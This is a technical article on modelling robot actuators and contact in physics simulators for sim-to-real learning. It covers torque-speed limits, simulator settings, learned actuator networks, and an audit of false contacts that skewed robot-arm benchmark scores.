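A hypothetical motor has a 60 V supply, 10 pole pairs, a resistance of 0.1 ohm, an inductance of 0.0001 henry and a flux of 0.01 weber. Its voltage limit is 32.9 V. Producing 6 N m takes 40 A, and the formula gives a top speed of 271 rad/s at that torque. A simplified model that leaves out v_d gives 289 rad/s, only 7 per cent more. The error in torque is much larger. At 271 rad/s, the simplified model allows 8.7 N m, which is 46 per cent too much, because the torque limit falls steeply with speed there.

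At half that speed and the same current, v_d uses only about 1 per cent of the available voltage, so the simple equations work well for a brushless motor at moderate speed. A robot that sprints near its motors' top speed needs the curve. In BlackPanther2's simulated tests, the refinement added another 0.7 m/s.

The refined model also includes the correction for magnetic saturation given earlier. Tao and colleagues apply this correction in the simulator, while Shin and colleagues compensate for saturation on the robot by looking up the measured current that produces each torque. Either approach works, but using both would correct for the same loss twice. The effect is considerable, since the Hound's recommended peak torque is the point at which torque has fallen 20 per cent below what a linear relation to current would give.

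The curve also depends on how the drive electronics control the motor. Some drives send current along the d-axis to weaken the magnets' effect and reach higher speeds. Tao and colleagues suggest this flux weakening as a future improvement, and a robot that already uses it can exceed the limits their formula gives.

### When two joints share a mechanism

All these rules assume that each motor drives one joint. On the Hound, the motors for the hip and knee sit together at the hip. If the thigh swings while the knee stays locked, the knee's gears travel round with the thigh, and the knee motor has to turn just to keep up. With gear ratios G_hip and G_knee, the speeds are

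hip motor speed = G_hip × hip speed

knee motor speed = G_knee × knee speed + hip speed

The motors together must supply the same power as the joints deliver, which fixes the torques:

hip motor torque = (hip torque − knee torque / G_knee) / G_hip

knee motor torque = knee torque / G_knee

Now suppose the invented joint sits at both the hip and the knee, with a 10:1 gearbox on each. The knee motor then has a stall torque of 10 N m and a no-load speed of 200 rad/s. With the knee turning at 15 rad/s, the torque available there depends on the hip:

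| Hip speed | Knee motor speed | Driving torque available at the knee |
|---|---|---|
| −15 rad/s | 135 rad/s | 32.5 N m |
| 0 rad/s | 150 rad/s | 25 N m |
| +15 rad/s | 165 rad/s | 17.5 N m |

A limit based on the knee's own speed would give 25 N m in every row. Limits set joint by joint would also allow the hip to exert 60 N m while the knee exerts 60 N m in the opposite direction. This requires 6.6 N m from the hip motor, which exceeds its cap of 6 N m.

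Shin and colleagues therefore clip torques in motor space. At each step, the simulator converts the joints' speeds and commanded torques into motor speeds and torques, clips each motor's torque to its envelope, and converts the torques back. Clipping one motor's torque can change the torque at both joints. In this example, cutting the knee motor's torque from 6 to 4 N m would reduce the knee joint's torque by 20 N m and increase the hip joint's by 2 N m.

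Anyone copying the conversion from the 2023 preprint should check the torque equation, which almost certainly contains a misprint. It uses the inverse transpose of the gearbox matrix in the speed equation, but the power balance requires the transpose. As printed, it would multiply the joint torque by the gear ratio instead of dividing by it.

### Where the clipping belongs

The simulator should clip the torque after the joint controller has computed it, and should do so at every physics step. Huang and colleagues' policy, for example, acts 50 times a second while the physics engine takes 200 steps. With those rates, the loop looks like this:

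```
every 0.02 s:
    target = policy(observation)
    repeat 4 times:
        read joint angle and speed
        torque = Kp * (target - angle) - Kd * speed
        torque = clip_to_envelope(torque, speed)
        torque = apply_power_cap(torque, speed)
        torque = torque - friction(speed)
        advance physics by 0.005 s using torque
```

For joints that share a mechanism, the conversion to motor space and back goes inside `clip_to_envelope`. Friction is subtracted last because it is a mechanical loss outside the motor, and both Google DeepMind and Wang and colleagues subtract it after clipping. If the engine already simulates the joint's friction, the line that subtracts it should be removed so that friction isn't counted twice.

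If the simulator clips torque only when the policy acts, it will use an outdated joint speed. A joint that accelerates at 400 rad/s² gains 8 rad/s between two policy decisions. If the invented joint starts at 8 rad/s, its available torque falls from 60 to 20 N m in that time, but the simulator would still allow 60 N m. If the simulator clips at every step, 200 times a second, the speed is out of date by at most 2 rad/s and the torque limit is off by at most 10 N m.

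NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* describes the same order for the actuator models in its Isaac Sim simulator: on every physics step, an optional delay, then the controller, then any clamping stages. Clamping is also optional, so an actuator can run without it. An engineer can store these models in the robot's file, so that they apply in any compatible program that loads it. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Core (Actuators)* still marks this feature as experimental and warns that setting names may change.

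### Limits that the simulator ignores

Isaac Lab and MuJoCo both offer a DC motor with a sloping limit and a separate cap, but they name the settings differently. Google DeepMind gives the correspondence:

| Quantity | Isaac Lab | MuJoCo | Invented joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall torque | `saturation_effort` | `nominal:stall_torque` | 100 N m |
| No-load speed | `velocity_limit` | `nominal:no_load_speed` | 20 rad/s |
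| Torque cap | `effort_limit` | `saturation:torque` | 60 N m |

"Saturation" means the stall torque in one program and the cap in the other, so it is easy to swap the two values by mistake when moving a robot between the programs.

**Missing values.** In Isaac Lab, a torque limit defaults to infinity if it is missing from both the user's settings and the robot's file. A value in the file may also be only a placeholder. For example, DexRobot, which makes robot hands, documents a tool that gives every joint a default force range of −20 to 20. On a rotating joint this means 20 N m, or 400 N at the tip of a 5 cm finger. The simulator enforces this limit correctly, but the limit is so high that it has almost no effect.

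**Built-in joint drives.** Isaac Lab has explicit and implicit actuators. With an explicit actuator, Isaac Lab computes and clips the torque before passing it to the physics engine. With an implicit one, the engine computes the torque in its own joint drive as it solves for the motion. Implicit actuators are generally more accurate with long time steps, but they support only a constant torque limit, so a limit that falls as joint speed rises needs an explicit actuator.

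`velocity_limit` affects the torque limit of an explicit DC motor, but an implicit actuator ignores it and needs `velocity_limit_sim` instead. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd*, in version 2.0.2, stops with an error if a user gives an implicit actuator different values for the two, but a user who sets only `velocity_limit` may not get this error.

Torque also has two limits. For explicit actuators, `effort_limit` clips the torque, while `effort_limit_sim` sets a second limit inside the engine and defaults to one billion. Anyone who checks only `effort_limit_sim` will think the joint has no torque limit.

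Friction values can also change meaning between simulator versions. Isaac Sim 4.5 treats joint friction as a coefficient without units, while version 5.0 and later treat it as a torque. A measured friction of 0.44 N m is therefore correct only in the newer version.

In MuJoCo, `ctrlrange` limits the command and `forcerange` limits the torque. If an actuator takes target angles as commands, `ctrlrange` limits only those angles and leaves the torque unrestricted. An example in the documentation of ros2_control, a framework that connects controllers to robot hardware, declares an actuator with a stiffness of 25,000 and a command range of 0 to 2, but no force range. On a rotating joint, a difference of 0.01 radians between the target and actual angles would produce a torque of 250 N m, and a difference of one radian would produce 25,000 N m.

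The two limits also have separate switches. According to MuJoCo's *MjActuator.cs* (version 2.2.2), turning off the force switch disables force clamping, so a force range in the file has no effect. MotrixSim's *MJCF XML Reference*, which documents the same file format for another simulator, describes an automatic setting, on by default, that makes these switches unnecessary. Old files that set the switches by hand are worth checking in case they turn force clamping off.

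MuJoCo's DC motor has a less obvious version of this problem. In position mode, its controller converts the angle error into a voltage, which can grow without limit unless the user sets `controller:Vmax`. With unlimited voltage, back-EMF no longer restricts the torque, so the torque limit stops falling with speed and only the constant cap remains. This happens even if the stall torque and no-load speed in the model file are correct.

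The `saturation:current` setting can cause the opposite error because it is meant to be set to the motor's continuous current. Peak current is several times higher, so the simulated robot may be far too weak to jump. Google DeepMind suggests using its heating model to approximate short bursts. The motor model omits magnetic saturation, and its voltage equation has no d-axis term, so the curved boundary requires custom code.

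mjlab, a lightweight framework for robot learning, also has built-in motor constraints, according to Tao and colleagues. Whatever the framework, a short test on one joint is more reliable than reading the settings.

### Testing one joint

The test measures how fast a joint accelerates when the controller commands much more torque than the motor can produce. The engineer fixes the robot's body in the air, turns off gravity, removes the joint's angle limits and friction, and locks the other joints. The target angle stays 10 radians ahead of the joint's current angle. With a stiffness of 50 N m per radian and a damping of 1 N m per rad/s, the controller initially commands 500 N m, far above the motor's real limit.

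If the invented joint turns a leg with a total inertia of 0.5 kg m², including armature, its speed should be as follows:

| Time | No limits | Constant limits | Slope with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 rad/s | 6.0 rad/s | 6.0 rad/s |
| 0.10 s | 91 rad/s | 12.0 rad/s | 11.4 rad/s |
| 0.15 s | 130 rad/s | 18.0 rad/s | 14.8 rad/s |
| 0.20 s | 165 rad/s | 20.0 rad/s | 16.8 rad/s |

A missing torque limit is obvious within 0.05 seconds of a test. The test must run longer to distinguish a sloping limit from a constant one, because the two are the same until the joint passes 8 rad/s.

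Speed is a better measure here than the torque the software reports. Isaac Lab's explicit actuators record the torque before and after clipping, but for implicit actuators the reported torque is only an estimate, because the PhysX engine doesn't expose the real value. Torque can instead be calculated from the motion, as inertia times acceleration.

A second run checks braking. The joint starts at 15 rad/s with the target 10 radians behind it. If the full 60 N m is available for braking, the joint stops in 0.125 seconds. If stopping takes noticeably longer, the simulator is also reducing the braking torque, which the engineer may not have intended.

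The quickest check is to halve the torque limit and repeat the first run. If the speeds don't change, the simulator isn't applying that setting. The test should use the same configuration files and start-up code as training, since later code can overwrite a limit that was correct when the robot loaded.

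## Learning an actuator model from robot data

The clipping and friction rules above compute a joint's torque from its present command and speed. In some actuators, torque also depends on the joint's recent history. The springs in ANYmal's joints cause this. A harmonic drive flexes and sticks, so the same command can produce different torques depending on whether the load is rising or falling, an effect called hysteresis. Artificial muscles, which shorten when filled with compressed air, also have strong hysteresis, and their behaviour drifts with temperature.

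Engineers can write equations for these effects, but the equations tend to contain many constants that are hard to measure. They can instead record the real actuator and train a neural network to reproduce its behaviour. The network can either replace the equations, predicting a torque from recent commands and motion, or add a correction to them. The physics engine still computes the rest of the simulation.

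### The 2019 actuator network for ANYmal

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, introduced this method on ANYmal. An earlier set of equations for its type of actuator had nearly a hundred parameters. The network has six inputs, the position error (target angle minus actual angle) and the joint speed at three moments:

torque = network(error and speed now, 0.01 s ago and 0.02 s ago)

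The older readings help the network infer quantities missing from the inputs, such as the motor's own speed. The network has only three hidden layers of 32 units, so it can run at every physics step.

The team collected data by moving ANYmal's feet up and down in sine waves of 5 to 10 cm at 1 to 25 Hz. The feet repeatedly touched and left the ground, and people pushed the robot. Recording twelve joints 400 times a second gave more than a million samples in under four minutes. Networks trained on a narrower range of frequencies made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally.

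Each sample also needs a label, meaning the torque that the network should have predicted. ANYmal can supply one because its joints measure their own torque, with a resolution of 0.2 N m. The team compared the network with an ideal actuator that delivers every commanded torque instantly:

| Average torque error | Network | Ideal actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings held back from training | 0.74 N m | 3.55 N m |
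| Recordings of the learned policies | 0.97 N m | 5.74 N m |

A policy trained with the ideal actuator fell before completing one step on the real robot, its limbs shaking violently. A policy trained with the equations, which the team had tuned by hand for more than a week, did the same. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that neither model captured the delays properly. A policy trained with the network ran at 1.5 m/s on the robot, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation. It beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25 per cent and used the joints' full torque of 40 N m and full speed of 12 rad/s.

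These results don't show that ANYmal needs a network. Bjelonic and colleagues later got a stronger version of the robot to walk with 49 parameters fitted by automatic search, whereas the 2019 team had tuned by hand. The equations may have seemed inadequate in 2019 partly because they were poorly tuned.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* supports this reading. Its experiments used a servo with a 210:1 gearbox and compared models by how far the simulated joint strayed from the real one over ten seconds. A model with only three fitted parameters (stiffness, damping and armature) was off by 0.50 degrees on average, and a network with about 1,200 weights, fitted to the same recordings, by 0.43 degrees. A network trained on torques from a test stand did worst, at 0.81 degrees, because the test-stand data covered mostly steady motion.

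The choice of data therefore mattered more than the choice between a network and equations. The comparison is a little unfair to networks, though, because these received only the present state, and a network's main advantage over a simple formula is that it can use history. It seems sensible to fit the simple model first and train a network only if the remaining error is large or clearly depends on past motion.

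### Learning without torque sensors

Most robots can't measure joint torque, so they can't supply the labels that ANYmal's network needed. A network can predict velocity instead. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays KLASK, a tabletop game in which magnets under the board drag each player's striker. Their network predicts the striker's next velocity from ten steps of past commands and velocities. It was trained on 12.5 minutes of recordings and learned from them how quickly the motors can really accelerate.

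Policies trained with this network worked on the real table even without domain randomisation, while those trained with an ideal PD controller failed immediately even with it. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) uses a similar network for a skid-steer loader, a small construction machine. The network predicts the wheels' speed 0.02 seconds ahead, and a simulated controller then applies whatever torque is needed to follow the prediction.

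Speed depends on the load as well as on the motor, so a model of speed may be wrong for loads that the recordings didn't include. This is a minor problem for a striker that always weighs the same, but an arm that throws balls and lifts dumbbells carries different loads, so it needs a model of torque.

### The Unsupervised Actuator Net

Fey and colleagues, whose clipping rule appears above, developed such a model for the harmonic drives in their robot's arm. Their Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN) keeps the commanded torque and adds a correction, δτ:

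simulated torque = commanded torque + δτ

The network computes δτ for one joint from that joint's last 20 position and velocity errors, which cover a tenth of a second. All six arm joints share one network. Sharing gives the network examples under many different loads, because joints near the base carry more weight than those near the gripper. It also makes memorising features of the whole arm harder, such as the forces one link's motion exerts on another.

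Nobody knows the right value of δτ at any moment, so the team could not train the network on labelled examples. They used reinforcement learning instead, treating the network as a policy whose actions are the corrections:

1. The simulator picks a random moment in the recordings and puts the simulated arm in the recorded state.
2. It replays the torque commands that the real arm received, and the network adds a correction at every 5 ms step.
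3. The reward is higher the closer the simulated joint angles stay to the recorded ones, with a small bonus for smooth corrections.

An episode lasts 20 seconds, or 4,000 steps. Small errors in the correction at each step would gradually move the simulated arm away from the recording, so the network has to learn corrections that remain stable over a long run.

To record the data, the team sent square and sine waves to one joint at a time while the others held still, using 12 combinations of amplitude and frequency for each type of wave. This took about 50 seconds per joint. They then sent random torques to all the joints at once for about five minutes. They left out data from trained policies because they wanted to cover the arm's range of motion rather than one way of moving.

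### Six ways to model a throwing arm

To test whether UAN helped, the team trained throwing policies with six ways of handling the arm's actuators and ran each policy on the real arm. They bolted the arm to a fixed base for this comparison so that the robot couldn't fall over.

| Treatment of the actuators | Result |
|---|---|
| Unmodified simulator | Strayed widely on the real arm and never threw the ball |
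| Domain randomisation | Unstable on the real arm |
| Randomisation, with a policy that estimates the arm's properties as it moves | Unstable on the real arm |
| Network like ANYmal's, with torque labels estimated from motor current | Good throw in simulation, worse on the real arm |
| Friction, damping and armature fitted to the recordings | Good throw in simulation, worse on the real arm |
| UAN | Longest real throw and smallest gap between simulation and reality |

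The fourth and fifth rows are the most worrying. Both models were based on data from the real arm and produced promising throws in simulation, so an engineer who looked only at the simulated distance could easily have approved either policy.

The network in the fourth row was trained on motor current, which is a poor measure of torque in a harmonic drive. The experiment therefore doesn't show that UAN would beat ANYmal's method on a robot with real torque sensors. The current-trained network's error stayed bounded over a five-second throw but diverged over the five-minute recordings, so a check on short clips alone would have missed the problem.

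With the arm reattached to the four-legged robot, the policy learned to lean back, push with the hind legs and swing the arm forward. The robot used a small bucket on the end of the arm to throw a 100 g ball about 20 m. The real throw went slightly further than the simulated one, possibly because the simulator modelled the contact between ball and bucket badly.

In the dumbbell task, the arm was too weak to raise a 5-pound dumbbell by moving its joints directly to an upright position. The learned policy pitched the whole body backwards to swing the weight up, and on the real robot it lifted 10 pounds (4.5 kg) and held it for more than five seconds. The policy would have been less likely to learn this movement if the simulated arm had had too much torque.

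A learned correction can also push a joint's torque past its limit. Suppose the simulator clips the invented joint's torque to 25 N m at 15 rad/s, and the network then adds 5 N m in the direction of motion. The joint now gets 30 N m, more than its motor can produce at that speed. Clipping the sum to 25 N m prevents this.

### Artificial muscles

UAN starts from a commanded torque, which a robot driven by air pressure doesn't have. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) worked with PAMY2, a four-joint arm. Two artificial muscles pull each joint in opposite directions through tendons, and a single command raises the pressure in one muscle while lowering it in the other. The tendons rub as they pass through the arm, and the friction depends on the arm's pose.

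Their Generalized Actuator Network (GenAN) predicts the full torque on all four joints from the present and three previous joint positions and commands. Like UAN, it learns from joint positions, but it doesn't need reinforcement learning. The team calculates how a change in the predicted torque would change the next simulated position, and adjusts the network directly to reduce the position error. For a single joint, the relation is

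position error = (time step)² × torque error / inertia

With PAMY2's time step of 0.002 seconds, a torque error of 1 N m moves a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² off course by 0.00004 radians in one step. The same error moves a joint with a tenth of the inertia ten times as far. Training on position therefore penalizes torque errors more when they have a larger effect on the motion. In the full calculation, the inertia is a matrix that also accounts for how each joint's torque moves the other joints. *NeuralActuator* (2026) also trains a torque model through a simulator, using recorded motion instead of torque labels.

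Schneider and colleagues tested the benefit by training a second network on torques calculated backwards from the recorded motion. After one simulated second, GenAN's position error was 32 per cent lower than the second network's. An analytical muscle model with 37 fitted parameters was much less accurate than GenAN, and so was a version of UAN adapted to muscles, even after the team tried 200 combinations of settings. The researchers think UAN did poorly because its network receives the commands and the simulated positions but never the true positions. With an ordinary motor, the target angle is a fair substitute for the joint's true position, but a muscle command gives much less information about that position.

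Policies trained with GenAN transferred to the real arm without further training. In table tennis, the robot returned 96 of 100 balls to the other side of the table, compared with 75 with the network trained on calculated torques. Policies trained with either network did about equally well at reaching for a target and at swinging a ball on a string into a cup, probably because those tasks tolerate larger errors. The ball on the string weighed 54 g, half as much as the end of the arm, and the recordings had not included it. GenAN still worked with this moderate change in load, but the team expects much heavier loads to cause errors.

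The training data consisted of 2,500 random movements of two seconds each, or about 1.4 hours. For the reaching task, 1,000 movements (33 minutes) worked just as well. But the tendons stretch and the 3D-printed parts deform, so the team has to regularly collect new data and retrain the network.

### Making the real joint follow the simulator

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, work in the opposite direction. They leave the simulator's actuator simple and program the real motor to imitate it. The simulated joint obeys

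inertia × acceleration = Kp × (target − angle) − D × speed + outside torque

For a servo with a 99:1 gearbox, they chose an inertia of 0.1 kg m², a Kp of 30 N m per radian and a D of 3.46 N m per rad/s. With those values, an undisturbed joint moves to a new target without overshooting and covers 90 per cent of the distance in about 0.22 seconds.

On the robot, a controller in each motor's drive runs 500 times a second. It first computes the motion that the simulated joint would make in response to the policy's target. A feedforward part works out the torque that should produce this motion, using a rough model of the motor, and a feedback part corrects any deviation. An optional third part, the disturbance observer, estimates the torque that the motor model can't account for:

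unexplained torque = commanded torque − (inertia × acceleration + damping × speed)

This quantity includes friction and outside loads, and the controller cancels it by adjusting the motor current. The team measured how far the real motion deviated from the simulated motion in two tests, one with a single joint and one with a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight:

| Controller | Single joint | End of the arm |
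|---|---|---|
| Factory controller | 2.8° | 37 mm |
| Hand-tuned PD controller | 1.9° | 4.7 mm |
| Reality shaping | 0.15° | 2.6 mm |
| Reality shaping with disturbance observer | 0.10° | 1.3 mm |

The team also tried ASAP, which uses real runs to learn corrections to the policy's actions. It did little better than the factory controller, because its corrections grew larger than the policy's actions and made training unstable. This may be due more to the set-up than to ASAP. In the experiments with the 210:1 servo, a correction method modelled on ASAP reproduced the real motion as accurately as a learned torque network.

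The tests were gentle, with nothing like a sprint or a high jump. The single joint swung 20 degrees each way every 2.5 seconds, so it never needed to exceed 0.9 rad/s. The controller also worked on a humanoid and a wheeled robot, but the humanoid only walked forwards and the wheeled robot drove up a slope.

Reality shaping can't supply torque that the motor doesn't have. Yamamori and colleagues say that the real joint follows the simulated one only within the motor's bandwidth and saturation limits, and their controller clips the current at a maximum. Suppose the simulated joint accelerates a leg with an inertia of 0.5 kg m² at 100 rad/s² while turning at 15 rad/s. This takes 50 N m, but the real joint in this made-up example can supply only 25 N m at that speed, so the real leg falls behind the simulated one no matter what the controller does. The simulated joint's equation has no torque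 limit, so the engineer still has to add one before training.

The approach works best for slow, high-torque, high-friction joints. It also treats each joint's inertia as constant, which is reasonable with a high gear ratio, because the rotor's inertia dominates, but not for the low-geared motors in many walking robots.

The methods make quite different demands on the robot:

| Method | Data from the robot | Signals needed | After a change of actuator |
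|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal's network | Under 4 minutes, 12 joints at once | Joint angle, speed and torque | New data and network, perhaps a new policy |
| UAN | About 10 minutes | Joint angle and speed, commanded torque | New data and network, perhaps a new policy |
| GenAN | 33 to 83 minutes | Joint angle and command | New data and network, perhaps a new policy |
| Reality shaping | A short test with a swinging pendulum | Joint angle, and direct control of motor current | New controller settings, in principle the same policy |

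The last column is the least certain. Hwangbo and colleagues found that their policies kept working through three months of heavy use, even with a new drive whose spring was three times stiffer. Reality shaping should let a team keep a policy when the motors change, but Yamamori and colleagues did not test this by moving a policy between two kinds of motor.

### When a policy exploits the learned model

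A network trained on recordings can be badly wrong about motions missing from the recordings, and training may lead the policy towards those motions. On this view, learning the actuator model replaces a known error, such as a torque limit set too high, with errors that nobody can find by checking a settings file.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied the Robotic World Model, a network that replaces the whole physics engine for an ANYmal robot and predicts the next state of the robot's body as well as its joints. He rebuilt the model, trained it on a public recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, and trained policies inside three of the resulting simulators. In those simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulation, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

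The recording contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases. The policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that walks well.

The three failing policies had higher imagined returns (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than a policy trained inside the version of the model that the original developers released. That policy had an imagined return of 2.07 but fell in only 10 per cent of the physics episodes.

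Singh built the physics simulation himself and did not test anything on a real robot. Walking in the simulation is at least possible, since the developers' own policy fell only once in 80 episodes. The result is a very clear example of simulator exploitation.

It applies only partly to actuator networks, however. With ANYmal's network, UAN or GenAN, the physics engine still computes gravity, balance and contact, so a robot that tips over in simulation does fall. The learned part can only get the torque wrong, but that is enough to cause trouble, particularly near the motor's limits. A network trained only on slow motion has no data to show what the motor can do at 15 rad/s, and it may well predict the full 60 N m there.

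The table-tennis robot provides direct evidence of the problem. GenAN's training movements were fairly smooth, so the reward included a penalty on abrupt commands. When Schneider and colleagues cut that penalty to a fifth of its usual weight, the policy became jittery, moved in ways that the recordings didn't cover, and returned 54 balls out of 100 instead of 96.

The team also trained five copies of GenAN, whose outputs tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce. The simulator picks one copy at random at each step, and the reward falls when their outputs differ. Without this penalty, the robot returned 82 balls, and with a single network it returned 83. Using five copies made no consistent difference in the other two tasks with the full dataset, but in the reaching task it helped more as data became scarce.

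Disagreement between networks is not a reliable safeguard, though. Singh tried a similar penalty in a rebuilt simulator with five prediction heads, but one policy learned to stand still and another fell in every episode.

More accurate predictions don't guarantee better policies. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of the released model on data from his physics simulation. All 18 then predicted that physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk. Low error on recorded motion is therefore a weak reason to trust a learned model. Running an existing walking policy inside each copy was a better guide to which ones would produce walking policies. However, all the copies descended from one model, and the test requires a policy that already works.

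The easiest precaution with an actuator network is to record a wider range of motion than the policy will be allowed to use. Ramachandran and colleagues recorded commands of up to 0.7 m/s and then limited the policy's commands to 0.4 m/s in each direction. After training, an engineer can compare the joint speeds and position errors in the policy's simulation logs with those in the recordings. If the policy often goes outside the recorded range, the network needs data from the states the policy reaches there. The engineer should also clip the network's output to the measured torque-speed envelope, which still holds at speeds that the recordings never reached.

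## Checking contact, friction and timing settings

Clipping torques to what the real motors can produce does not limit the forces from the simulated floor. A policy can still gain speed or height from a floor with too much grip or bounce. *ConCent* (2026), a robot manipulation project, reports that training in simulation often exploits unrealistic contacts and produces policies that fail to transfer. It addresses this by restricting training to the kinds of contact seen in a real demonstration. Without such a demonstration, the engineer has to check the simulator's settings one by one.

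### How engines approximate contact

Ideal rigid bodies never overlap, and they push on each other only where they touch. Friction can't exceed the friction coefficient μ times the force N that presses the surfaces together:

friction ≤ μ × N

When the surfaces slide, friction also points directly against the sliding.

At each time step, the engine needs forces that obey these rules at every contact at once. This is difficult because whether a contact sticks, slides or separates depends on the forces, which the engine doesn't know yet. Most engines solve an easier problem and accept a side effect. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, compare the main approaches:

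| Approach | Engines | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Friction limit shaped like a pyramid instead of a cone | PhysX, ODE, DART | Friction depends on the direction of sliding |
| Simplified sliding rule | Chrono | Sliding contacts lift off the surface |
| Simplified sliding rule and softened contact | MuJoCo, Drake | Lift-off, overlap under load, and creep where static friction should hold |
| All the rules | Kamino, Simple, Dojo | None from the contact model, but the solver may not converge |

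Engines match the approaches only approximately, because each engine customises its solver. Beker and colleagues also list RaiSim with the engines that use all the rules, but Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) found in *Contact Models in Robotics* that RaiSim's friction doesn't point exactly against the sliding.

The side effects can be large enough to matter. A four-sided pyramid allows friction of μN along each of two axes, so it allows √2 × μN along the diagonal, which is 41 per cent too much. With the simplified sliding rule, a sliding foot floats at a height of about

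gap = time step × μ × sliding speed

That is 4 mm for a step of 5 ms, a μ of 0.8 and a speed of 1 m/s. Softened contact also removes true static friction. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slowly slips down however hard the fingers press.

Two engines can also produce the same motion with different contact forces. When a robot stands on four feet, many ways of sharing the load among them produce the same motion, and the one the solver returns can depend on its starting guess or the order in which it processes the contacts. A reward that penalises hard footfalls may therefore have a different effect in another engine.

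To save time, engines often stop the solver after a fixed number of iterations, which adds further error. Solvers that handle one contact at a time need little computation per iteration but converge slowly when a heavy body rests on a light one. In Le Lidec and colleagues' test, such solvers failed to converge with a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1 g cube.

Engines also differ in how they push overlapping bodies apart. PhysX tries to remove the whole overlap within one step, while MuJoCo spreads the correction over several. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated can overlapping the floor of a basket. With a 10 mm overlap, the can left the floor at 0.04 m/s in PhysX and 0.24 m/s in MuJoCo. With a 20 mm overlap, it left at 4.20 m/s in PhysX and 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo. A foot that sinks into the ground could also get a very different push from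 each engine, and neither engine always pushes harder.

These differences may not matter much for ordinary walking. Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same controller on a simulated four-legged robot with several contact models. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon differed between models. The controller planned its movements from a model rather than learning them by trial and error, so the test measures sensitivity to the contact model, not exploitation of it.

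Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, argues that grasping tolerates much less error, because a hand holds a light object through many lasting contacts that are all close to slipping. He also points out that a simulator's name no longer identifies its physics. Isaac Lab, for example, can run on PhysX or on MuJoCo's solver through Newton. In NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, the task, rewards and training loop stay the same when the physics engine changes, which makes engines easy to compare. Because it is also easy to forget which engine a policy was trained with, the training record should include the engine, its version, the solver and the time step.

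### SIMUGUARD and the can that flew out of the basket

A contact can also be entirely false. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an audit of five benchmarks for robot arms, using a tool they call SIMUGUARD. In one episode, a policy puts a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4 ms step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure.

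SIMUGUARD records the position, speed and contacts of every body at every physics step. It then looks for suspicious motion in three stages:

1. It selects an object that touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed speed by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step. The object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms, and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
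2. It discards the event unless the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as a fall from its earlier height would explain.
3. It discards the event if the robot was pushing something that carried the object, such as a basket, unless the object moves at least 1.5 times as fast as its carrier.

These stages detect unexplained motion rather than false contacts, so the team looked for the cause by comparing the reported contacts with the positions of the shapes. In the can-and-basket task, PhysX typically reported an overlap of 21.5 mm at the moment of launch. One step earlier, the two pieces involved had typically been 15 mm apart. The can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so it could not have reached the basket wall, and the reported overlap was false.

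The team traced the error to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. When the engine calculates the distance between two shapes, it rejects triangles below this threshold as too thin. Even a right triangle with 1.8 cm sides falls below it. The calculation can then stop early and return a false overlap. PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold. When the team ran PhysX's contact code on 20 recorded false contacts, the old threshold reproduced all of them and the new one reproduced none. Four real contacts kept their correct depth.

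SIMUGUARD can also replay an episode exactly and change one physics setting just before the launch. This allowed the team to test whether a failure depended on the ejection. The table gives the success rates before and after they removed the episodes with confirmed artifacts:

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Episodes | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
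| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | HyVLA | 220 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | π0.5-DROID | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | GR00T N1.7-DROID | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |

Most scores changed by no more than about two points. The large change on RoboDojo comes from only 40 episodes. The scores of eight other models on RoboDojo, each evaluated on 360 episodes, changed by at most 0.9 points.

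The effect was much larger on the five RoboTwin tasks that involve thin-walled containers, where 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact. With the threshold corrected, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and HyVLA's successes rose from 90 to 94. HyVLA had led by 90.0 to 83.1 per cent in the original audit of these tasks, so the fault had made LingBot-VA seem worse than it was. The gap between 98 and 94 is too small to conclude that LingBot-VA is the better policy.

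Two other errors had less effect on the scores. In LIBERO, 650 of 2,000 stored starting positions had objects up to 38 mm inside the floor or table. In RoboLab, some objects stuck to an open gripper.

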